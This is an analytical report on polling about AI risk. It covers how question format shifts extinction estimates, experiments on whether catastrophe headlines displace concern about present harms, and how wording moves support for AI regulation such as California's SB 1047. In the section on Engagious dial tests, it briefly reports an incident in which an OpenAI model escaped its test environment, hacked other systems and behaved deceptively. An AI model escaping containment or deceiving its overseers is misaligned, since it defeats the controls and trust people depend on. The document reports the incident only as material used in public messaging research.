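Critics also suspect that anchors had already influenced forecasts in the tournament. The background material for the AI question listed seven earlier estimates, four of them exactly 5%. The AI experts began with a median of 6% and finished at 3%, close to the listed estimates. But superforecasters had access to the same material and ended at 0.38%. Anchoring alone can't explain both results, unless superforecasters are much better at resisting it, as one critic believes.

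By September 2024 the institute had not tried the odds version on experts or superforecasters, according to Karger. It had tested whether the two groups could persuade each other. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, the journal version of the tournament study, that neither group materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion. This suggests that the forecasters were not making up numbers on the spot. However, they could hold a firm view on whether AI is dangerous and still give numbers that depend on the form of the question.

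Experts also vary widely in how much practice they have with this question. In the tournament, 44% of the experts had spent more than 200 hours on work related to existential risk in the previous year. AI researchers in general may be closer to the public in this respect. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that many AI experts, though highly skilled in machine learning, had limited exposure to the main concepts of AI safety, and that the least familiar were the least concerned. The institute's argument about considered views applies poorly to these researchers.

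The nearest direct test of question format on AI researchers was about subjective experience in AI rather than catastrophe. In May 2024, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues asked 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults when an AI system would be able to feel and perceive (*Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, 2025). Some respondents gave a probability for each fixed date, such as the chance by 2100. Others gave the years in which they expected the chance to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. After fitting a curve to each person's answers, Dreksler and colleagues found no significant difference in the median forecast between the two versions.

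The two question formats produced more consistent forecasts in the middle of the range than at the ends. With fixed dates, the public's median probability for 2100 was 60%, but with fixed probabilities, their median year for reaching 90% was 2075. Researchers gave 70% by 2100 with fixed dates and reached 90% in 2100 with fixed probabilities. People who had to name a year could not answer "never", which Dreksler and colleagues think may have made their forecasts earlier. A question about extinction could easily have the same flaw, and "never" is a much more common view on that topic.

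Surveys of experts vary what they ask about more often than how people answer. The 2023 survey of AI researchers asked its 2,778 participants several differently framed questions about extinction. On the question that Kestin and Soares adapted, the median was 5%, but a minority gave very high numbers, which raised the mean to 16.2%. A headline writer can therefore report either figure for the same question.

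Other surveys first ask respondents to assume something about the future. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked its superforecasters to suppose that extremely capable AI would arrive by 2070, their median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 more than quadrupled, to 1%. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a survey from May and June 2026 that likewise asked experts about several AI harms under specific scenarios for the pace of progress. A careful person should give different answers to different questions, so differences of this kind aren't errors. In another of the institute's projects, people sceptical of AI risk put the chance of disaster by 2100 at 0.1%, but the chance of a wider set of bad outcomes over the next 1,000 years at 30%.

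Reports can also misstate what experts' numbers mean. One question put to the institute's long-running expert panel asked members to predict what share of the panel would later judge AI progress to have been "rapid". The report presented the average answer, 23%, as the probability of rapid progress. The institute corrected the wording after commenters on *Introducing LEAP*, the panel's announcement, pointed out the difference.

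### Using a public percentage

Answers depend so much on how the question is asked that neither 2% nor 1 in 30 million should be reported as the public's real estimate of the chance of extinction from AI. The percentage box could have kept answers too high, and the ten examples could just as easily have pushed them too low. It would therefore be a mistake to use the 2% to calculate how much safety is worth, or to conclude from the 1 in 30 million that people are calm.

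These surveys better support a rougher conclusion, that few respondents treat extinction as certain and many don't rule it out. The polls by The Argument and by Elsey and Moss, which asked about likelihood in words instead of numbers, are consistent with this. They also show how opinion divides, which a single median cannot do. The share of respondents who give a probability above some threshold, such as 10% or 50%, is also less likely than a median to jump when a few people change their answers.

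Comparisons within one format are also useful. If a pollster asks about AI, nuclear war and pandemics in the same way, which risks people rate as more likely can be informative even when the percentages themselves are not. If the pollster repeats the question a year later with the same wording, answer boxes and examples, a large change in the whole distribution is evidence that opinion has moved. Switching from percentages to odds between surveys would invalidate the comparison.

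Morris suggests asking respondents whether a risk is higher or lower than a known one, such as being struck by lightning, instead of asking them for a number. Most people can answer that more easily than they can choose between 0.001% and 0.000001%. A pollster would still have to give randomly assigned groups different comparison risks, because someone who has just read about lightning may not give the same answer as someone who has just read about car crashes.

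## Whether describing catastrophe displaces other worries

People who can't give a consistent probability of AI catastrophe can still become more worried about it, and people disagree about whether that worry displaces others. According to *Big bang, low bar*, an article on risk assessment in public debate, a 2023 editorial in *Nature* urged readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *AI and the falling sky* likewise argues that headlines about existential risk divert attention from immediate threats. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that Britain's House of Lords called fears for human existence exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues.

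Some AI safety campaigners have almost the opposite complaint, that warnings about extinction leave most people unmoved. If they are right, the warnings can't take much public attention away from other worries, though they could still take up the time of ministers and editors.

### Five headlines about extinction

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested the critics' claim on 10,800 people. The researchers recruited 3,000 Americans through Prolific on 1 February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons on 21 May, and 4,800 Americans on 13 June. One randomly assigned group read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another group read about present harms, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers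 had used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the stories would differ only in subject.

Participants then rated statements about existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In the first experiment, Hoes and Gilardi asked how likely it was that AI would "cause or be capable of causing" each outcome. They came to suspect that this question mixed likelihood with severity, so in the second experiment they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be if it happened. In the third, they used all three questions.

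The table shows how the extinction headlines changed people's ratings. The adjusted p-value is the probability of an effect at least that large if the headlines made no difference, corrected for the number of effects tested. Researchers usually call an effect statistically significant if this value is below 0.05.

| Rating | Experiment | Scale | Effect of extinction headlines | Adjusted p-value |
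|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | First | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
| | Third | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate risks | First | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| | Third | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate risks | Second | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
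| | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate risks | Second | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people think AI was slightly more capable of causing an existential disaster. Ratings rose by 0.28 on a five-point scale, which is 7% of the distance from the bottom to the top. In the first experiment, the same headlines also raised ratings of AI's capability to cause immediate harm, whereas distraction would have lowered them. Perhaps reading that AI could end humanity makes people think it is powerful enough to do smaller damage too.

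One result from the second experiment does look like distraction. People who had read about extinction thought immediate harms would matter less, by 0.42 points out of ten, though the adjusted p-value narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance. The effect disappeared in the third experiment, which is more trustworthy because it had more participants and each of them rated every statement instead of one chosen at random. But half the participants in the second experiment were British and everyone in the third was American, so a small effect in Britain remains possible.

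People rated immediate risks above existential ones for capability and likelihood, and about equal for impact, whatever they had read. In the University of Zurich press release *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Gilardi says people are "much more worried" about present risks. But the three questions did not measure worry. Biased software and misinformation already exist, so anyone should rate them as more likely within ten years than the end of humanity.

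### What the ratings leave out

Rating scales let respondents raise their scores for every risk at once. Suppose someone rates misinformation at 7 and extinction at 6.5, then reads the headlines and moves extinction to 7.2. Their concern about misinformation has not changed, but if a pollster asks for the single greatest risk, they will now name extinction instead of misinformation. Any question that permits only one answer works this way, including Quinnipiac's choice between human misuse and autonomous agents. Extinction headlines could therefore push present harms down a ranking without making anyone less worried about them.

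Hoes and Gilardi also collected rankings in their first two experiments. They asked about the importance of other social issues and about signing a petition for responsible AI development, and in the second experiment they also asked about support for AI policies. The main text of their article reports none of these results, so the headline finding applies only to the ratings.

The House of Lords was concerned with policymakers, who have to prioritize, so their attention is more like a ranking than a rating. A parliamentary committee has a fixed number of hearings, and a research funder that spends more on one problem has less for the rest. An experiment on newspaper readers can't show whether a government that holds a summit on extinction then neglects a bill on facial recognition. To find out, researchers would have to study hearings, budgets and legislation. In the press release, Hoes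 says only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

### Messages meant to make people act

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for the Seismic Foundation, the agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, make the campaigners' complaint in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. They want the public to press for AI rules that would also guard against catastrophe, and they argue that campaigns should start from everyday harms. To test this, they tried out messages on 1,063 Americans from online panels on 20 and 21 October 2025.

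The study tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, to find those most likely to make people take action, such as signing a petition or contacting a representative. Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four of the messages at random, and the person picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs scored highest on average. Those about children also scored well, and their scores were the most consistent of any theme. Existential risk came last. It was the worst or second-worst theme in most demographic groups, although it came fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

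Because the test was a forced choice, its scores rank extinction below job loss as a message but don't establish that it is weaker than saying nothing. The test also measured only what people found compelling, since nobody signed a petition or contacted anyone as part of it. The focus groups suggest caution about the winning theme too, because participants cared about jobs but seldom connected their own employment with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

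In this research, people's level of concern about an AI risk did not match how motivating they found messages about it. Trippenbach and colleagues cite polls in which around 60% of people were concerned about losing control of AI. In the Seismic Foundation's five-country survey of June 2025, 57% were concerned about AI's effect on jobs and 60% about its effect on relationships. The questions differed, but people appear about equally concerned about all three. They still found messages about jobs far more compelling than messages about extinction.

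Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, ahead of those about inequality and existential risk, even though an attack with such weapons would also be a catastrophe. The poor response to existential risk may therefore be specific to extinction. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid reminders of death and struggle to engage with a danger unconnected to their own lives. They acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that either mechanism applies to AI.

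Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) is more encouraging for people who want to warn about catastrophe. In a dial test, participants turn a dial as they listen to a script, and researchers watch which lines win them over. Engagious ran two rounds of focus groups with conservative and liberal men and women, on 28 and 29 July and on 13 and 20 August 2026. Its summary doesn't name a client or give the number of participants. A script succeeded if it made catastrophe seem plausible and built support for safety rules.

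In July, the script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies. Liberals found these warnings fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. By August, Engagious had replaced them with the story of the "Hugging Face" incident, in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment, hacked others and engaged in deception. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that the story had a sizable persuasive effect and that talk of catastrophe no longer came across as scaremongering.

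The incident may not be the only reason for the result. Engagious also replaced a weak argument that AI makes people "dumber" with one that it is dehumanizing, and the new script admitted that the danger sounds like science fiction. Without a control group, nobody can separate the effects of these changes. The result can still be reconciled with the October test, where extinction was a short message competing against others. The August script raised catastrophe only after discussing jobs, harm to children and privacy, and then a real incident. The present harms helped make the larger danger believable instead of competing with it for attention.

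Participants in the July round supported all six policies in the script whether or not they worried about catastrophe. A campaigner who only wants those policies may not need to persuade anyone that AI could end the world.

### Frightening and hopeful articles

Johanna's *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk* reports an experiment, done for a master's degree at Oxford, that separated the effect of reading about catastrophe from the effect of tone. The experiment randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to one of three articles about catastrophic AI. One article covered only the dangers, another emphasised promising efforts to reduce them, and the third moved from fear to hope.

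The frightening article raised perceived risk the most. Among its readers, 9% gave existential risk from AI the highest of seven ratings, compared with 2% of the control group. All three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI. Average support was highest among readers of the hopeful article, but the differences between the three could be due to chance. People who thought regulation would work were more likely to support it, which may be why the hopeful article did at least as well as the frightening one. The frightening article had the strongest effect on support for a six-month pause in some AI development.

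These results suggest that descriptions of catastrophe do affect people to some degree. Readers of the frightening and hopeful articles were also slightly more likely than the control group to say they would look for more information or start a conversation about the risks. But only one article represented each tone, so some other feature of the text could explain the differences. Johanna also warns that the dissertation tested too many things without firm hypotheses.

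### Does it matter if AI "thinks"?

Critics of AI journalism often object to *anthropomorphic* language, which attributes human abilities to machines. If describing a program as thinking makes people fear it, the wording of news stories and survey introductions could inflate concern about loss of control. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested this on 815 Americans between January and May 2026.

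Participants answered questions before and after reading seven or eight pages about either language models or recommendation systems. Hou and colleagues gave half of them a version with humanlike wording but the same substance. In one passage, the humanlike version said that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while the plain version said that nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them".

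The humanlike wording made little or no difference. Across both technologies combined, the results for 12 of 13 outcomes favoured the conclusion that the two versions had similar effects, and the result for the other was inconclusive. The outcomes included loss of control, job replacement and AI's overall effect on society. For language models alone, the result on loss of control was inconclusive, so the wording may have had a small effect on that outcome.

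A separate group of 97 people read unedited extracts about catastrophic risks and major harms, including one extract that compared AI's potential power with that of nuclear weapons. Afterwards, their average view of AI's effect on society was more negative. The data were about 147,000 times more probable if the average view had changed than if it hadn't. Their expectations and preferences about AI replacing human workers stayed much the same, which is a little more evidence that describing catastrophe doesn't displace other worries. The result on loss of control was inconclusive, although views on that would seem the obvious ones for such extracts to change.

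These readers also became less confident in safety testing, but that finding is less secure. Hou and colleagues asked the same question about society before and after the reading, but they used different questions about testing, in a fixed order. The later testing questions may have drawn more pessimistic answers regardless of the reading.

### Electricity and the fate of humanity

Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, found something closer to an increase than a decrease in concern about AI's other effects after people read about its use of electricity. If worries about AI competed with each other, that concern should have fallen. They randomly assigned 2,142 Americans to read about AI's environmental benefits, its environmental costs, or nothing, and attributed each message to either a scientist or a journalist. Participants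 then rated their views on scales from −100 to 100.

The control group was mildly positive about AI's effect on the environment, with an average of 8.5. The favourable message raised the average by about 21 points and the unfavourable one lowered it by 29. The unfavourable message also lowered expectations of AI's effect on humanity by 10.5 points, although it was about energy and emissions. The favourable message had no clear effect on those expectations. Whether the message came from a scientist or a journalist made little difference.

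Policy views moved much less than beliefs. Support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies averaged 42 in the control group, and the unfavourable message raised it by 5.4 points, less than a fifth of the change in environmental beliefs. Brodeur and colleagues tested for an effect only in the predicted direction (a one-sided test) and got a p-value of 0.027. A two-sided test would have narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The favourable message had a bigger effect on a policy that closely matched its content, raising support for subsidising AI-controlled heating and cooling by 15 points.

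### From worry to signatures, and two months later

The only experiment here that followed people over time was about jobs. For *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy between 10 October and 4 November 2024. Participants read either no statement or a fictitious politician's pessimistic, optimistic or balanced statement about automation and AI.

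Among people shown no statement, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement, which predicted fewer jobs and worse conditions, raised that share by 6.7 percentage points. It also made people 12 points more likely to mention job losses when they gave their reasons, but had no significant effect on their willingness to sign a petition. The optimistic and balanced statements each reduced that willingness by about three points. Across the whole sample, almost 43% said they would sign one of the petitions on offer, but only about 3% did, so tests that measure people's stated willingness to act may overstate how many will.

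| Message | Effect on beliefs or concern | Effect on policy support | Later follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction headlines (Hoes and Gilardi) | AI seems slightly more capable of existential harm; no consistent fall for immediate harms | Not in the main results | None reported |
| Frightening article on catastrophe (Johanna) | Largest rise in perceived risk | More support for a federal regulator and a pause | None reported |
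| Humanlike wording (Hou and colleagues) | Little or none | Not measured | None |
| AI's environmental costs (Brodeur and colleagues) | More pessimism about the environment and humanity | Small rise for regulation | None reported |
| Pessimistic statement on jobs (Battiston and colleagues) | More mentions of job losses | 6.7 points more want intervention | No effect after about two months |

Battiston and colleagues questioned 2,991 of the participants again in December 2024 and January 2025. By then, the groups no longer differed in their demand for intervention or in their support for any particular policy. With roughly 750 people in each group, the researchers would probably have detected an effect as large as the original 6.7 points, but they could easily have missed one half that size. Donald Trump's election and the collapse of the German government had happened in the meantime, and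 may have outweighed the effect of a short statement about automation.

No comparable follow-up exists for messages about catastrophe. Kestin and Soares found that their Harvard audience agreed even more strongly after the talk that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority, but they surveyed the audience as the event ended. Battiston and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that the effects of messages fade faster when they only bring a subject to mind than when they give people new information. If that holds for AI, the effect of a story about a real incident may last longer than that of a warning from a chief executive. Engagious could test this by questioning its August participants again.

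## Whether support for AI regulation survives rewording

How people rank AI's risks depends on the list they are given, and how probable they say a catastrophe is depends on the answer format. A third position in the dispute over AI polling accepts both points but holds that support for oversight is more stable. On this view, people may not know whether they fear job loss or rogue machines more, but most want the government to make AI companies take precautions, however a pollster phrases the question. Elsey and Moss took roughly this position in 2023, when they described support for a pause in AI research as robust to different framings.

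The claim that support for AI regulation survives rewording is ambiguous. A majority could stay on the same side under every wording while shrinking from 80% to 55%. People could also favour "oversight" every time but change their answers about what it should consist of, depending on the other options offered.

### Seven polls on one California bill

The best-documented case is SB 1047, a bill that California's legislature passed in August 2024 and the governor vetoed a month later. It would have required companies to test their largest AI models and take precautions against catastrophic harm. The American Prospect, a progressive magazine, reported that the bill covered only developers who spent over $100 million on training, which was more than the estimated cost of any model known at the time.

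Supporters and opponents of the bill both commissioned polls. The lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, a co-sponsor of the bill, paid for David Binder Research's *California Likely Voter Survey* (2024). The AI Policy Institute ran three polls that summer. The Future of Life Institute's *SB 1047 Survey* (2024) reproduces the first questionnaire, and the AI Policy Institute's *Poll* reports the second result. The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, commissioned the survey that Rosenblatt describes in *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (2024). YouGov's national poll for another co-sponsor appears in Economic Security Project Action's *Registered Voter Omnibus* (2024).

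The last poll, published as the AI Policy Institute's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*, was unusual because opponents in the debate wrote it together. The institute agreed the wording with Dean Ball, a research fellow at George Mason University's Mercatus Center who was sceptical of regulating AI.

In the table, bold marks the phrases most likely to have moved answers.

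| Poll | Dates and sample (2024) | Key wording | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| David Binder Research, for the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm | 18–22 May; 800 likely California voters | Companies must "test for **safety risks**" and add "**reasonable safeguards**" against "**catastrophic harm to society**" | 77% support |
| AI Policy Institute, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute | 9 July; 1,000 Californians | Supporters fear "**biological weapons**"; opponents say supporters are "**fear mongering**" and warn of "**red tape**" | 59% support, 20% oppose |
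| AI Policy Institute | 4–5 August; 1,000 California voters | The survey set "**biological weapons**" against harm to "**innovation**" | 65% support, 25% oppose |
| California Chamber of Commerce, reported by Rosenblatt | 9–12 August; 1,005 likely California voters | "**Small startup companies**" could pay "**tens of millions of dollars in fines**" for defying "**state bureaucrats**" | 28% support, 46% oppose |
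| AI Policy Institute, reported by The American Prospect | Late August; Californians | Companies must "conduct **safety tests**" and face liability for "**catastrophic harm**" | 70% support |
| YouGov, for Economic Security Project Action | 11–13 September; 1,136 registered voters nationwide | Almost the same description as in May | 78% support, 12% oppose |
| AI Policy Institute with Dean Ball | 13–14 September; 1,018 likely California voters | Opponents fear "**centralization of power**" and harm to "**open-source AI**"; supporters fear "**biological weapons**" | 62% support, 25% oppose |

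The Chamber's poll is the only one in which more people opposed the bill than supported it. It is also the only one that didn't indicate what the bill was for. Its question described a new state agency, fines, and companies that might leave and take jobs with them, but didn't mention safety, testing or any kind of harm.

The preceding question had also prepared respondents to object to the bill. They read that experts estimated AI could bring California up to 11 million new jobs and $400 billion in investment within five years, and were asked how important it was for the state to lead the industry. Eighty percent said it was very or somewhat important. Respondents then read that the bill might drive the industry away.

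A Democratic strategist told The American Prospect that this was a *push question*, one loaded with one side's arguments to sway the answer. The Chamber replied that the wording came directly from the bill's text on penalties. The bill did contain penalties, and at that point it would also have created a state division to oversee developers. But the phrase "small startup companies" is hard to reconcile with a threshold of $100 million.

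The co-sponsors' questions, by contrast, favored the bill. They gave blackouts and biological weapons as examples of what it would prevent and mentioned no costs to companies or the state. Support under this description was 77% among Californians in May and 78% nationwide in September.

The jointly written poll is the most informative of the seven because Ball, a critic of the bill, had a say in how it presented the opponents' case. In the AI Policy Institute's own July and August polls, the opponents' arguments included an accusation of fear-mongering, and only 16% of respondents sided with the opponents. In the joint poll, the opponents had better arguments, about concentrated power and leaving long-term risks to national government, and 28% agreed with them. Support for the bill was still 62%, close to the 65% in early August.

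That poll also gives some idea of how support might hold up in a hard-fought campaign. Supporters led by 37 points on the opening question. When the same respondents then chose between fuller arguments for and against, the lead fell to 26 points. When the poll named prominent people and organisations on each side, including Elon Musk for the bill and Nancy Pelosi against it, the lead fell to 15 points and supporters no longer had a majority, with 48% siding with them and 33% with critics. The questions weren't identical, so the decline doesn't measure persuasion alone.

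### Why the seven polls are not an experiment

The seven polls differed in much more than wording, so they cannot isolate its effect as a split-sample experiment would. David Binder Research interviewed people by phone as well as online, while the AI Policy Institute used web panels. YouGov's sample was national. The Chamber offered "neutral" as an answer where others offered "not sure". The bill also changed in August, when lawmakers amended it to meet many of Anthropic's objections.

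Other differences between surveys can matter as much as a change of wording. In January 2023, Monmouth University asked Americans about a federal agency that would regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medicines, and 55% were in favour and 41% against. Three months later, Rethink Priorities (2023) used very similar wording and found 70% in favour and 21% against. Most of that 15-point gap in support must come from something other than the wording, perhaps the samples, earlier questions or heavy news coverage of AI that spring.

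Still, wording and question order probably explain most of the Chamber's result. Its fieldwork began four days after the AI Policy Institute's second poll ended, yet support was 37 points lower. Four days of news and a different panel are unlikely to have caused so large a drop. It is unknown how much of it came from the mentions of fines, bureaucrats or the threat to jobs, or from the preceding question, and finding out would take a split-sample experiment that removed one element at a time.

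Smaller differences are even harder to interpret. Support rose from 59% in July to 65% in early August, but opposition also rose, from 20% to 25%, because fewer people were undecided. Among those who took a side, support was 75% in July, 72% in August and 71% in the joint poll in September.

Removing the undecided option can also change the balance. In a YouGov poll sponsored by Economic Security Project Action, 78% supported the bill, 12% opposed it and 10% were not sure. The next question, which had no "not sure" option, asked whether the governor should sign or reject the bill; 80% said sign and 20% said reject. If nobody else changed sides, four-fifths of the undecided chose rejection. The sponsor's press release, *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024), led with the 80% figure.

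In the July poll, support weakened when the questions moved from opinion to action. Respondents liked most of the bill's contents, from emergency shutdown (73%) to the new state division (53%), and 59% supported the bill overall. But 52% wanted the governor to sign it, and only 47% wanted their representatives to vote for it. Opposition also fell on these two questions, and more than a third of respondents were unsure on each. Asked how a representative's support for the bill would affect their own vote, 47% said it would make no difference.

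These results suggest that people respond to what a question tells them a law would do. Most support AI rules when told the rules are about safety, even if they also hear a reasonable case against them. They do not support a law simply because it regulates AI, and they can turn against one if they hear only about its costs.

### Eight questions about federal oversight

The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) tests a larger set of wordings on one national sample. The institute surveyed 1,007 likely voters from opt-in web panels on 10 and 11 June 2026 and compared eight questions on federal oversight. Its *AI Toplines* (2026) gives the full wording of each question, including any argument against oversight.

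| Question, in published order | Argument against oversight | For oversight | Against, or for the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government testing for national security risks | Government influence over companies; slower AI development | 59% | 23% |
| Formal safety review before release | Red tape; slower innovation; government control | 65% | 19% |
| Required or voluntary review | None | 65% | 22% |
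| Focus on safety review or on AI opportunity | Need to stay ahead of foreign competitors | 69% | 19% |
| Safety review before release or light-touch oversight | Red tape; slower innovation | 68% | 20% |
| Government-led or company-led standards | Companies understand the technology best | 62% | 24% |
| Mandatory guardrails or no regulation | None | 78% | 8% |
| Bill requiring safety tests before release | Slower innovation; too much government control | 71% | 13% |

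The pro-oversight option led by at least 36 points in all eight questions, six of which stated an objection to it. This is good evidence that the direction of opinion is stable. The size of the majority is less stable, and the AI Policy Institute acknowledges on the survey's web page, *The AI Safety Majority*, that it "depends on the question".

The highest figure, 78%, came from a question that made the choice easy. The guardrails option was described as stopping AI from helping to create bioweapons and from evading human control. The other option was described only as making users responsible for any illegal activity and imposing no extra rules on companies, with no mention of possible benefits such as cheaper products or faster medical research.

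Question order may also have raised support. If respondents saw the eight questions in the published order, support was lowest on the first and highest on the last two. By then, they had read repeatedly about cyberattacks and bioweapons and considered three statements about losing control of AI.

None of the eight questions asked people to accept a drawback to themselves. An October 2025 poll by Demand Progress, an advocacy group that favours regulation, suggests that even a mild drawback lowers support. *Multiple Polls Show Americans Support Government AI Rules* (2025) reports that 79% of voters wanted companies to prove their systems safe before release, while a smaller majority, 57%, wanted more government oversight "even if it means slower AI progress". The two questions described different policies, so the 22-point gap can't all be attributed to the drawback.

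An argument about China can also reduce the lead. When the AI Policy Institute asked about shared international safety standards, its question included opponents' warning that China would keep developing AI without restrictions. Support was 55% and opposition 26%, which is still about two to one but a smaller lead than any in the table.

Voters aged 65 and over favoured the bill requiring safety tests by 83% to 4%, but those aged 18 to 34 favoured it by only 46% to 32%, according to the crosstabs from the AI Policy Institute (2026). Yet 75% of the younger group chose guardrails over no regulation. That group had only 215 people, and careless clicking may have added to the inconsistency, but young adults' preference for oversight seems to depend more on the question than older people's does.

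A survey with a random sample and a less partisan sponsor also found majority support for more AI regulation. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply* (2026) reports that 68% of adults thought the government had done "too little" to regulate AI, the same share as in spring. The question did not mention a specific policy or danger. "Too little" can also express a very mild view, since someone who wants one modest rule can sincerely choose it.

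The AI Policy Institute's highest figures need the most caution. In the June survey, 86% agreed that the most powerful systems should have a guaranteed "off switch", 84% agreed that Congress should address the "serious risk" of losing control, and 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control. Respondents could agree or disagree with each statement, but none were shown the opposite statements, so acquiescence probably raised the figures. The statement about Congress also assumes that the risk exists, as does the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction.

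### When the alternative changes

The same survey found much larger swings than the 19-point range across its eight questions on oversight. It asked voters to choose between policies in pairs. One policy was a temporary ban on building AI more powerful than today's until research proved it safe. The ban beat no regulation by 63% to 17% but lost to mandatory guardrails by 66% to 21%.

The report mentions split-sample experiments, but the crosstabs list the full sample for both of these questions, so the same people answered both. At least 42% of voters must have chosen the ban when the alternative was no regulation but not when guardrails were an option. A campaigner could accurately report that 63% would ban more powerful AI, and a lobbyist could just as accurately report that 21% would.

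Opinion on data centres shifted in the same way. Voters favoured a ban on new data centres in their community by 57% to 21% when the alternative was to allow them with no AI-specific rules. When the alternative was to allow them with AI guardrails, 38% chose the ban and 47% chose the regulated data centres. At least 19% of voters therefore supported the ban only when the alternative lacked AI guardrails.

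The ban's wording was identical in both pairings. The guardrails covered safety, security, transparency and extreme risks, and could include retraining for workers who lost their jobs, but they did not cover electricity, water or noise. Some people may object more to the AI than to the building that houses it, or the word "guardrails" may have reassured them about the whole project.

Other pollsters ask about data centres without offering any alternative. The University of Virginia's *Data Center Opinion Project* asked more than 3,200 adults whether they would favour or oppose one in their local area, and 65% opposed it. That is a reasonable measure of how people react to a proposed data centre, but the fall from 57% to 38% suggests it is a poor guide to how many would reject every possible deal.

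These reversals are consistent with the third position. Voters' support for a ban or for guardrails changed with the options offered, but they chose regulation over no regulation whenever they could. Guardrails may have done well partly because they looked like a sensible compromise between extremes and because their description listed their benefits. But compromise can't be the whole explanation, because voters also preferred required review to voluntary review by 65% to 22%, even though voluntary review was the moderate option in that question.

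### Pausing AI and building superintelligence

A pause is a more demanding test of support than a safety check, because it would stop some development altogether. YouGov asked about a pause in three ways in April 2023, soon after technology leaders called for one in an open letter. Elsey and Moss asked a similar question that month for Rethink Priorities. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* (2025) tested a newer wording on 1,509 adults. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports on a September 2026 survey in which the communications firm Bryson Gillette asked 1,000 registered voters about building "superintelligent" AI.

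| Poll | Key wording | Result |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov, April 2023 | A pause on some AI development, in three versions; one said that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed the letter | 58–61% support, 19–23% oppose |
| Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | "Some" technology leaders had signed; others disagreed | 51% support, 25% oppose |
| Verasight, July–August 2025 | "Some experts" propose a "temporary pause" until "stronger regulations are in place" | 67% favour, 16% oppose |
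| Bryson Gillette, reported by Mousicos, September 2026 | Companies building "superintelligent AI" | 58% oppose building it |

Elsey and Moss used more neutral wording than YouGov. They did not mention the large number of signatories, which might have suggested a consensus, and they briefly gave the other side's view. Support was seven to ten points lower than in YouGov's versions, but twice as many people still supported a pause as opposed it. The counterargument may not have caused the drop, because one of YouGov's versions also included a short statement of opposition, and support was still 60%.

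Verasight's question made a pause easier to accept by describing it as temporary, proposed by experts, and lasting only until better rules exist. It asked about AI that can "outperform humans at most tasks", which probably sounds more threatening than AI research in general, and it gave no argument against a pause. The 67% support it found is therefore not evidence that support grew from 51% in 2023.

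The choice of verb may affect support for AI regulation, as it did with "forbid" and "allow". CBS News found in September 2026 that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. The ban in the AI Policy Institute's survey would have made building more powerful systems "illegal for the time being". Only 21% preferred it to guardrails, although 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they could show that they could control it. Both policies would hold back powerful AI until someone had evidence that it was safe. But they covered different systems, and respondents only had to agree or disagree with the second, so the 61-point gap does not measure the effect of the word "ban" alone. The gap does show that agreement with a policy is weak evidence that people would choose it over others.

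The conditions stated in a question also matter. The 82% agreed to a restriction that would end once companies demonstrated control. In Bryson Gillette's survey, 58% opposed building superintelligent AI when the question stated no condition, and 61% expected humans to keep little or no control over it. Some opponents might accept it if they believed humans could control it, so asking about a system that humans would control could produce a very different figure.

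Bryson Gillette defined superintelligent AI as AI smarter than humans at nearly everything, including scientific research, strategy and persuasion. Shortly afterwards, on 29 September 2026, an executive order required federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" as their term for all AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in November. Someone who now reads a question about superintelligence that doesn't define it could be thinking of AI that surpasses humans or of any AI, including software that answers calls at a tax office. Pollsters who want to compare future answers with those from before the order will have to define the term.

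### State or federal rules

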